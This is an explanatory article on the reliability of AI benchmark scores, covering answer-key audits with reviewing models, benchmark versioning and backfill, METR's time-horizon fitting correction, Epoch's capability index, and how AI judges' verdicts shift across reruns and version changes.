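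A flagging method can work as intended and still miss most errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, each with a human label for the better one. A statistical method flagged 450 labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed pairs and found fault with 31.5% of the flagged ones and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Flagging helped find errors, but at those rates about nine in ten were outside the flagged group. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an AI system making the change itself, because the researchers used the errors Gemini had confirmed to build a repaired test set.

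### Several reviewing models

A second model can flag errors in the answer key that the first model also makes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested five models on 24 known faults in a biology benchmark. The best model found 54.2% of them, and the five together found 83.3%.

The extra models also raise more false alarms. In the worked example, the second model disagrees with all ten wrong keys, so reviewing its disagreements too would find every error. But it also gets 20 sound items wrong. If the first model got none of the same sound items wrong, people must read 50 items instead of 28. False alarms can be just as common in real benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a key in cybersecurity benchmarks whenever at least half the models agreed on a different answer. This produced 1,140 flags, and only 23.8% of those checked were real errors.

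Requiring more models to agree reduces false alarms but also discards candidate errors. In the audit of chatbot replies, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. That number fell to 118 when models from at least two of three companies had to agree, and to 38 when all three had to.

The models must also make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) studied three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), this rate averaged 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

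*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, use the same architecture, or are more accurate. A benchmark owner who picks the five strongest models may so get less independent advice than expected. Five copies of one model are an even weaker check. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor on 1,047 medical calculations and flagged the 26.6% that at least four copies marked as suspicious. Physicians then ruled on disputed labels. Repetition filters out a single copy's random slips, but not an error that the model makes every time.

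Looking at the whole pattern of results can work better than counting votes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's properties together. An item is suspect if its results don't fit the models' abilities, for example if strong models fail it and weak ones pass. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. The method needed answers from 114 models, which the owner of a new or private benchmark will rarely have.

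Software that compares model answers with the key can also hide the disagreements it is meant to find. An early version of the pipeline that Degtiarev and colleagues built sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key. After they fixed this, they found eleven times as many questions on which all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

### A random sample of agreed items

The benchmark's owner can directly estimate what a review of disagreements has missed by checking a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. If the worked example had 1,000 items instead of 100, the model would agree with the key on 720, and 20 of those keys would be wrong. A random sample of 100 of the 720 would contain about three wrong keys on average. An owner who found three could estimate that about 22 of the 720 keys were wrong and report that the reviewing model's score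 was probably about two points too high.

People have to read about 97 sound items to find three bad ones, and the estimate is rough because the sample could easily contain one error or five instead of three. Even if it contained none, up to about 3% of the agreed items could still be wrong.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a human check of labels that AI reviewers had agreed on for 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. People who could not see the labels checked 90 tasks and found two errors, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a category of 149. Applying that error rate to the whole category gives 149 × 2/25 ≈ 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The paper does not treat this as an upper limit, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

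A random sample can also show how many errors a correction missed. *SALUS* (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen items from a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found 68 errors. An official update had corrected some of the benchmark's labels, but 47 of the 68 errors remained.

### Reviewers who don't see which model gains

A reviewer who knows that a correction will help a particular model may judge the correction more kindly or more harshly. The simplest protection is to show reviewers the benchmark's answer and the model's answer without saying which is which. Having them work on the problem before they see either answer is safer still.

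For two of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. For the other four, reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review alongside the question. When two of them read the same question, they agreed on the source of the error 71% of the time.

A correction is hard to interpret when the reviewer has already seen the model's answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions whose authors could read the models' replies. An AI review raised 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. During later test runs, the authors corrected four more answers, and three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The model may well have been right all three times,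 but the authors knew its answers, so the matches are weaker evidence of this than three independent solutions would have been.

Independent solutions take a lot of expert time. At one working day per problem, a single mathematician would need about a year and a half to solve all 350 original FrontierMath problems, and no one person has the expertise for all of them. Hiding the model's name isn't enough if reviewers know that a certain model failed every item they are reviewing. A benchmark's owner can avoid this by mixing in randomly chosen items on which the model and the answer key agree, which also provides the random sample.

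## How can scores from different versions of a benchmark be compared?

A correction as large as FrontierMath's leaves a benchmark with two sets of scores, and some models appear in only one. To compare an old model with a new one, a reader needs a version label that shows what changed and a way to find out how much the change affected scores. The usual way is backfill, which means scoring older models on the newer version.

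### What a version label must fix

Scores that share a label such as "version 2" can be compared fairly if the label fixes the items, the reference answers, the harness, the grader, the settings and the code that combines the grades, but few labels cover all of these. When one does, two scores with that label should differ only because of the models and chance.

Even the set of problems can differ between scores reported under the same benchmark name. Some of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified don't run reliably on every organisation's machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Sonnet 3.7 and Epoch uses 484. Leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch excludes could in theory move a score by 3.2 percentage points, but Epoch puts the actual difference for GPT-5 Mini at 0.1 points.

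Settings and harnesses vary between evaluations, which can change scores. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a different harness changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The way a harness connects to the model can also affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user.

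Even a simple grading program's results can depend on the machine that runs it. In FrontierMath, a model submits a small Python function that computes its answer, and Epoch AI allows the function 30 seconds on typical hardware. A slow function could fail on one machine and pass on a faster one.

The SWE-bench team shows the release number of its harness beside each score on one of its leaderboards. It warns that scores from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, because 2.x receives the model's actions in a different format and no longer sets the temperature to zero. The release number sometimes changes when nothing relevant to the scores has changed, but at worst this discourages a valid comparison.

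Whether old results are still usable depends on what changed. Old responses can be rescored against a corrected reference answer, but a corrected question requires running the models again. Epoch's changelog for FrontierMath gives the number of corrected problems but doesn't separate corrected questions from corrected answers, so readers can't tell how many of the old results could have been rescored.

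### A mistake in METR's curve fitting

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of progress called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The task suite contains about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

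p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time a skilled person needs for that task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

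When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. But until 3 March 2026 its code found the values that maximised

C × L − β², with C = 10,

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. (METR weights it so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate.) Because the code subtracted β², it favoured smaller slopes and made every curve too flat. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

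Suppose, as a simplified example, that a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to test it on. If the correct slope, β, is 1, its 50% horizon is 2 × 4 = 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve by lowering β to 0.9, the horizon becomes 2 × 4^(1/0.9), or about 9.3 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of eight-minute tasks, the 50% horizon is 8 / 4 = 2 minutes with the correct slope and about 1.7 minutes with the flatter one. The penalty raises the strong model's horizon and lowers the weak one's, which exaggerates the progress between them.

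METR found the same pattern in its real results. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models' less, though it moved the older models' 80% horizons more. People found and fixed the mistake. They didn't need to rerun models or regrade transcripts, because the fault was in the last step of the calculation.

### How METR recorded the correction

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates. According to the entry for 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization penalty that had affected its measurements. The entry doesn't give the old values or the size of the change, but METR's separate analysis gives both, with a chart of the original and corrected horizons for all the models. The analysis code and raw data are also public, so outsiders can recompute both sets of horizons.

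METR called the measurements Time Horizon 1.1 both before and after the correction, so two different values for one model can have the same label. Anyone who quotes a 1.1 horizon from early 2026 therefore also needs to give the date. The number of attempts per task has varied too. METR gave it as typically eight in its analysis, but now gives it as six on the page.

METR handled the larger change, from version 1.0 to 1.1, more clearly. Version 1.1 has more tasks but follows the same method, and METR shows both sets of results on one page, with version 1.0 covering models released up to November 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original results took people eight hours or less, and that even the expanded suite was soon nearly too easy for the best models. METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on version 1.1.

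Copies of a result need correcting too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR's analysis but describes a model's score as the longest task the model can complete, when the score is a point on a fitted curve. A reader of that description would have no reason to expect a statistical correction to change the score.

The March correction was small compared with the overall uncertainty in the estimates. Two days after the fix, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that leaving out the public tasks would cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7. The error still mattered because the penalty pushed strong models' 50% horizons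 up, while chance can move an estimate either way.

Improving a model's results can lower its horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. A benchmark's owner could therefore lower the leading model's headline score by repairing short tasks that had been failing for technical reasons.

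*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much the results depend on METR's choices. It used code written almost entirely by AI to add uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The growth rate is therefore safer to compare across analyses than any single model's horizon.

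Even within one version of a benchmark, equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

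*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes another METR update, published on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New tasks change what the measure covers, so time horizons from this suite and version 1.1 are not directly comparable unless some models have results on both.

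### Indices that re-estimate old scores

In a combined index, a model's score can change even when its own results and the formula stay the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale using results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses the overlaps to work out which benchmarks are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles the item response theory that helped researchers find wrong labels but treats whole benchmarks as the test items.

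Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where α_b is the benchmark's slope, D_b its difficulty and C_m the capability of the model. The function σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If new results suggest that a benchmark is harder than previously thought, every model that did well on it gets some extra credit.

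The choice of scale also moves old scores. After each fit, Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Suppose that Sonnet's raw capability is 1, GPT-5's is 3 and a third model's is 4. The third model's published score is

130 + 20 × (4 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 160.

If new data lower GPT-5's raw capability to 2.9 and leave the other two models' unchanged, GPT-5's score stays at 150, but the third model's becomes 130 + 20 × 3 / 1.9, or about 161.6. The third model gains 1.6 points even though nobody has retested it and its raw estimate is the same.

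Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed, and that Epoch may revisit the two fixed points. Epoch is open about these revisions and its code is public, but a quoted score still needs a date. Epoch reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November 2026, and a reader who later finds a different number can't assume that anyone retested the model.

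Epoch also changed the fitting method in 2026. The previous method minimised the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. It included a small penalty on large values, much like METR's, but Epoch added it deliberately and published the formula. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

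The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% would on its own imply a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a cut-off at 99% would imply only 22 points. A model's other results reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice of cut-off still matters. A label for the index therefore has to identify the data and even seemingly minor details of the code.

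Epoch's cybersecurity index starts from its own fit and may lag behind updates to the general index, so two numbers shown side by side can come from different fits.

### Separating the revision from the models

Epoch changed its SWE-bench Verified tests in a more conventional way. On 12 February 2026, it released version 2.0.0 of its setup, with a new harness, new environments for running the code and new token limits (caps on how much text a model can process). Scores rose significantly. Epoch retested key models, and its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. It made three smaller updates by 6 March and logged each with a date and a note that it didn't expect existing scores to be affected.

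This keeps readers from accidentally mixing scores from the two setups. But older models that Epoch didn't retest are missing from the default graph, and the changelog doesn't separate the effects of the three main changes. For models tested under both setups, the backfilled scores at least show the combined effect.

Suppose an old model scored 60 on version 1 of a benchmark and a new model scores 72 on version 2. The owner then runs the old model on version 2, and it scores 67.

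| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 67 |
| New model | not tested | 72 |

The original scores differ by 72 − 60 = 12 points. Of these, 7 come from the revision, which raised the old model's score from 60 to 67, and 5 come from the new model's lead on version 2 (72 − 67). Without the backfilled score of 67, a reader would have credited the new model with all 12 points.

The split depends on the assumption that the revision helps both models equally. If the new model would have scored 70 on version 1, 10 of the 12 points would come from its lead over the old model on that version, and the other 2 from the revision's effect on its own score. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the revision helped the old model more than the new one.

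Revisions often affect models unequally. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam helped some models more than others, and METR's penalty affected strong and weak models in opposite ways. A new harness is especially likely to have unequal effects, because Epoch found that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models. A benchmark owner who can still run version 1 should test the new model on it and publish the old and new models' scores on both versions.

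Chance also limits what the split can show. If version 2 has 500 items and each model answers each item once, the 5-point lead has a standard error of about 2.9 points when the two scores are treated as independent, so the lead is less than two standard errors. Comparing the models item by item usually gives a more precise estimate of the lead, because both answered the same questions.

The backfilled score must also come from the same old model. If the provider has updated the model under the same name, or a different company now hosts it, the 7 points also include the effect of that change. The other part of the split may not measure ability, because the new model may have seen some of the items in training.

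When nobody can run the old model any more, it may still be possible to compare it with a newer one on the items that didn't change. The revision of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, for example, left 172 of the original 300 problems unchanged. If the benchmark's owner has each model's scores on individual problems, from runs with the same harness and settings, it can compare the models on those 172 without a rerun. The result applies only to those problems, which may be easier or harder than the corrected ones.

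### Freezing, revising, rolling and retiring

| Policy | Scores that readers can compare | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | All scores on the frozen version | Known errors remain | METR's Time Horizon 1.0 |
| Revising with backfill | All models tested on the new version | Reruns cost money, and withdrawn models drop out | Epoch's SWE-bench Verified setup from version 2.0.0 |
| Rolling updates | All scores from the same date | Quoted scores go out of date | Epoch Capabilities Index |
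| Retirement | Old scores with one another | New models get no score | SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI |

Freezing works well when the errors are few or affect all models about equally. It is a poor choice for a benchmark with as many errors as the original FrontierMath, where revising with backfill is better. The owner can still keep the frozen version, as Epoch did, so that readers can check an old claim against the version it was based on.

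Which older models are retested on a new version can affect how much progress the scores appear to show. Retesting only the best ones saves money but leaves out the weaker models needed to show a long-term trend. The benchmark's owner can reduce this problem by including some weak models and choosing the full set before seeing any new scores.

Rolling updates suit an index that must continually add new benchmarks, and such an index can still have version numbers. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026, with two new benchmarks and upgrades to three others. Readers can cite a numbered release. If an index changes with each new result, its maintainers can also give readers something to cite by saving a dated copy of all its scores, input data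 and code at every update.

Retiring a benchmark makes sense when a new version wouldn't solve the problem, for example because models have already seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, while the testing company Vals AI keeps its results on a page marked as an archived benchmark, and Epoch still shows its results under the label "Flawed". Keeping old scores visible with a warning lets readers who find one in an older article check where it came from and why to be careful with it.

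## How much do scores move when an AI judge is rerun or replaced?

A benchmark's scores can change when the AI judge is rerun or replaced, even if the benchmark's owner keeps the items, reference answers and transcripts fixed. Rerunning the same judge typically changes many individual verdicts but moves the total only slightly. A replacement judge can raise or lower every score, change the models' ranking or, in the worst case, give almost every answer the same mark. Researchers made the changes described below to measure their effects.

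### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a raw score, and software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The sampling temperature, T, sets how much chance matters. A token i with raw score z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose a judge is about to name the better of two answers, and its raw scores are 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B. At a temperature of 1 it names A 60% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0.1 the figure is 98%. The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

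This removes the random draw, but the raw scores can still vary slightly. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Companies that host models process many customers' requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order of additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the judge outputs, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

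*GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. With software whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, all 1,000 replies were identical. Settings that guarantee repeatable output reduce a system's capacity by about a third, and companies that sell access to hosted models currently offer no such guarantee.

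### Asking the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models grade the same material three times each, with the same prompt and settings. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each judge's grades were across the three runs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that gives 95% of items the same label would match its own earlier labels about 90% of the time by luck alone.

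When the judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. All three were less consistent when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, where even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points on the summaries. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary spread between runs.

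Random variation in verdicts matters more when a pass or fail can determine whether a company releases a model. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set the judge's temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1. Some items near the pass mark then flipped between pass and fail, with up to about 50% disagreement over 20 identical runs.

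Setting the temperature to zero helped, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba limited the judge to the highest-scoring token. Because these were close calls, the result doesn't show how often verdicts change across a whole safety test. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so some evaluators can't set it to zero.

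In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to judge each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that question. Half the questions had rates of no more than about 5%, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, so verdicts should flip less often on a benchmark with clearer winners.

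The 13.6% may also include more than random variation. Yagubyan says the order of the two answers was random, but elsewhere treats answer A as always shown first. If the order changed between runs, a judge that consistently favours the first answer shown would appear inconsistent.

Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. If a judge picks A in eight of ten runs and B in two, Yagubyan's measure gives 20%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, instead measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 8 × 2 = 16 disagree, so the same judge would have a flip rate of 36%.

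Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the tested models' answers held fixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The real rates could be higher, because the hosting platform may sometimes have reused a stored reply instead of running the judge again.

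The results differ on how much lowering a judge's temperature reduces variation. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut Yagubyan's flip rate by 79% for one judge and 43% for the other. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of a judge's scores for one item fell from 1.01 to 0.07. But *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tested models on judging the quality of software requirements, found no consistent relationship between temperature and variation.

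Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found that how much scores change on a rerun depends on the judge. Five models scored a company chatbot's answers ten times each. Setting the temperature to zero made Gemini 2.5 Flash almost perfectly consistent and the GPT-4o models more consistent, but hardly helped the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores even varied more at temperature zero than at 1.

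Haiku was the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's study but an erratic one in Lau's. Ayyagari mostly asked the judge to pick a winner and forced it to reply in a fixed format, while Lau asked for a score between 0 and 1. The material also differed, and because Lau's is private, nobody outside the company can find out which difference mattered. A judge that is consistent on one task may need retesting on another.

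Consistent verdicts can also give a false impression of certainty. In the earlier example, a judge that favours A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick A nearly every time at zero, so repeating the test would no longer show that the choice was close.

### Why totals move less than verdicts

When a judge is rerun, verdict changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in the overall score. If two runs disagree on 5% of 500 comparisons, 25 verdicts differ. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt a model, the net change is typically around √25 = 5 verdicts, or one percentage point. This fits the earlier finding that a rerun changed 21.2% of outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. With 50 comparisons and the same rate of disagreement, the typical change would be about three points.

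Ayyagari observed this cancelling in practice. Gemini's top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top model never changed either, but its top three differed in at least half of the comparisons between two runs.

Even a perfectly consistent judge would leave many close rankings uncertain. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models when Gemini was the judge. Removing all of the judge's random variation left the number at six, because the main uncertainty came from having only 500 prompts, and rerunning the judge can't reduce that.

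A one-point difference between an old table and a revised one may mean only that somebody reran the judge. A single pass that becomes a failure is even weaker evidence of a real correction, unless the reviser can point to a specific cause, such as a new reference answer.

### Three pairs of judges

Random variation tends to cancel out, but a new judge can change scores in one direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They had an older and a newer version of each of three open models score the same 348 research proposals, which were based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. The models were Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2.

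Zhang and Yang could download each model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and keep them fixed, so no hosting company could change a model without their knowledge. They wrote down their main tests before collecting the results for each stage. They used 48 proposals, some with known flaws and some without, and another 300 to check whether the results held more widely.

The table gives the results for the wider pool in standard deviations, a measure of how far the proposals' scores typically lie from their average.

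| New judge | Average change | Share of the old top 30% that changed | Change beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Qwen's shift was almost the same on the small set (0.31) and the wider pool. Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the small set, but the 95% confidence interval for the wider pool ran from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. Mistral's average is misleading because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

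The table's last two columns come from different parts of the paper and are inconsistent. The last column uses a second run of every judge to measure how much the selection changes without a new version. Adding that rerun noise back implies total changes of about 38% for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, so the 59% for Mistral is uncertain. That figure also depends on how the software breaks ties, since most of the proposals had the same score. For comparison, choosing 30% of the proposals at random would replace about 70% of the old selection.

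Mistral's scores collapsed because the new version failed at the last step, turning its assessment into a number. It was still reading the proposals, since it wrote comments specific to each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones slightly better than the old version's.

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer judges give different scores because they have more knowledge. They gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed the gap between old and new, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect.

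### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

- z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty.
- w is the weight that each criterion gets.
- b is an offset that raises or lowers all the totals.
- g turns the total into the published score, and a higher total normally gives a higher score.

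A new version of the judge can change any of these. If only b changes, every total rises or falls by the same amount. If the relative weights in w change, some proposals swap places in the ranking. If g becomes nearly flat, different totals produce almost the same score, so proposals are harder to tell apart.

Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally. The table shows how each change would affect three proposals.

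| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin (add 1) | Changed order (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7 |

Recalibration converts old scores to the new judge's scale with a single formula. It works for the moved origin, where the formula is to add 1, but not for the changed order. P and R both have an old score of 6.0, so any formula must give them the same new score. The new judge gives them 4.8 and 7.2, so someone has to score them again.

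When a new judge has lost resolution and gives nearly everything a 7, a formula can reproduce its scores by converting every old score to 7. This removes the gap between the judges, but also the information that made the old scores useful. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a judge, and propose a test of about 200 judge calls to identify the type of failure beforehand.

Real replacements don't fit neatly into these classes. Zhang and Yang classify Qwen as mainly a moved origin, and formulas fitted to 40 or more proposals from the wider pool typically removed at least about three-quarters of the average gap. But a formula fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Much of that variation was probably rerun noise, because a second run only weakly reproduced the individual movements.

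Gemma's individual score changes were much more repeatable. Its new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average shift was small and, reported alone, would have hidden most of the change.

The new Gemma was probably also a better judge. It separated sound proposals from flawed ones far more clearly than the old version, and its scores followed human ratings of soundness more closely than the other five judges' scores did. A benchmark's owner could have a good reason to adopt it, but would still need to rescore every old answer.

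Recalibration can help with some decisions but not others. Zhang and Yang later compared two hosted judges, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and found GPT-5.5 0.73 standard deviations stricter on the wider pool. With a pass mark of 6, the judges disagreed on 32.7% of the proposals, and recalibration cut this to 19.1%. Recalibration could not improve the choice of the top 30% because the formula did not change the proposals' order.

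### The silent-drift hypothesis

Researchers have long measured how harshly human examiners score essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to 12 judge models, using 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores on these essays differed by up to 219 points.

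Before the main data collection, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a version update would make a judge harsher or more lenient without changing its agreement with human scores. Anyone who monitored only agreement would miss the change. Sunkavalli measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and also falls if one scorer is consistently harsher than the other.

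| Change of judge | Change in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

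As predicted, all five updates changed the average by more than chance would explain. The hypothesis also required agreement to stay the same, but agreement measurably changed in four cases. In the fifth, Llama, the data could not establish that it had stayed the same. Sunkavalli therefore counts the hypothesis as refuted.

The correlations in the last column barely moved, because shifting every essay's score by the same number of points doesn't change a correlation. Someone who checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 using correlation, a common measure, would have seen a slight improvement and missed the 133-point fall in scores that showed up in Sunkavalli's measure.

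Sunkavalli wrote the plan before the main data collection, according to the paper's records, but kept it in a system under the author's control. A public copy went up only afterwards, so outsiders can't confirm the date. The paper reports two main predictions that failed, which makes it less likely that Sunkavalli adjusted the plan to fit the results.

In the essay audit, differences between runs of the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the Portuguese scores. Differences between judges accounted for about 32%, four times as much. Roughly half of that 32% came from some judges being harsher or more lenient overall, and most of the rest came from disagreement about particular essays.

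Human scores can help correct the judges' general harshness. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's offset and then subtracted it. The judges' typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because the judges' scores for individual essays still differed from the human scores, a limit that Zhang and Yang also found.

### Model rankings under another judge

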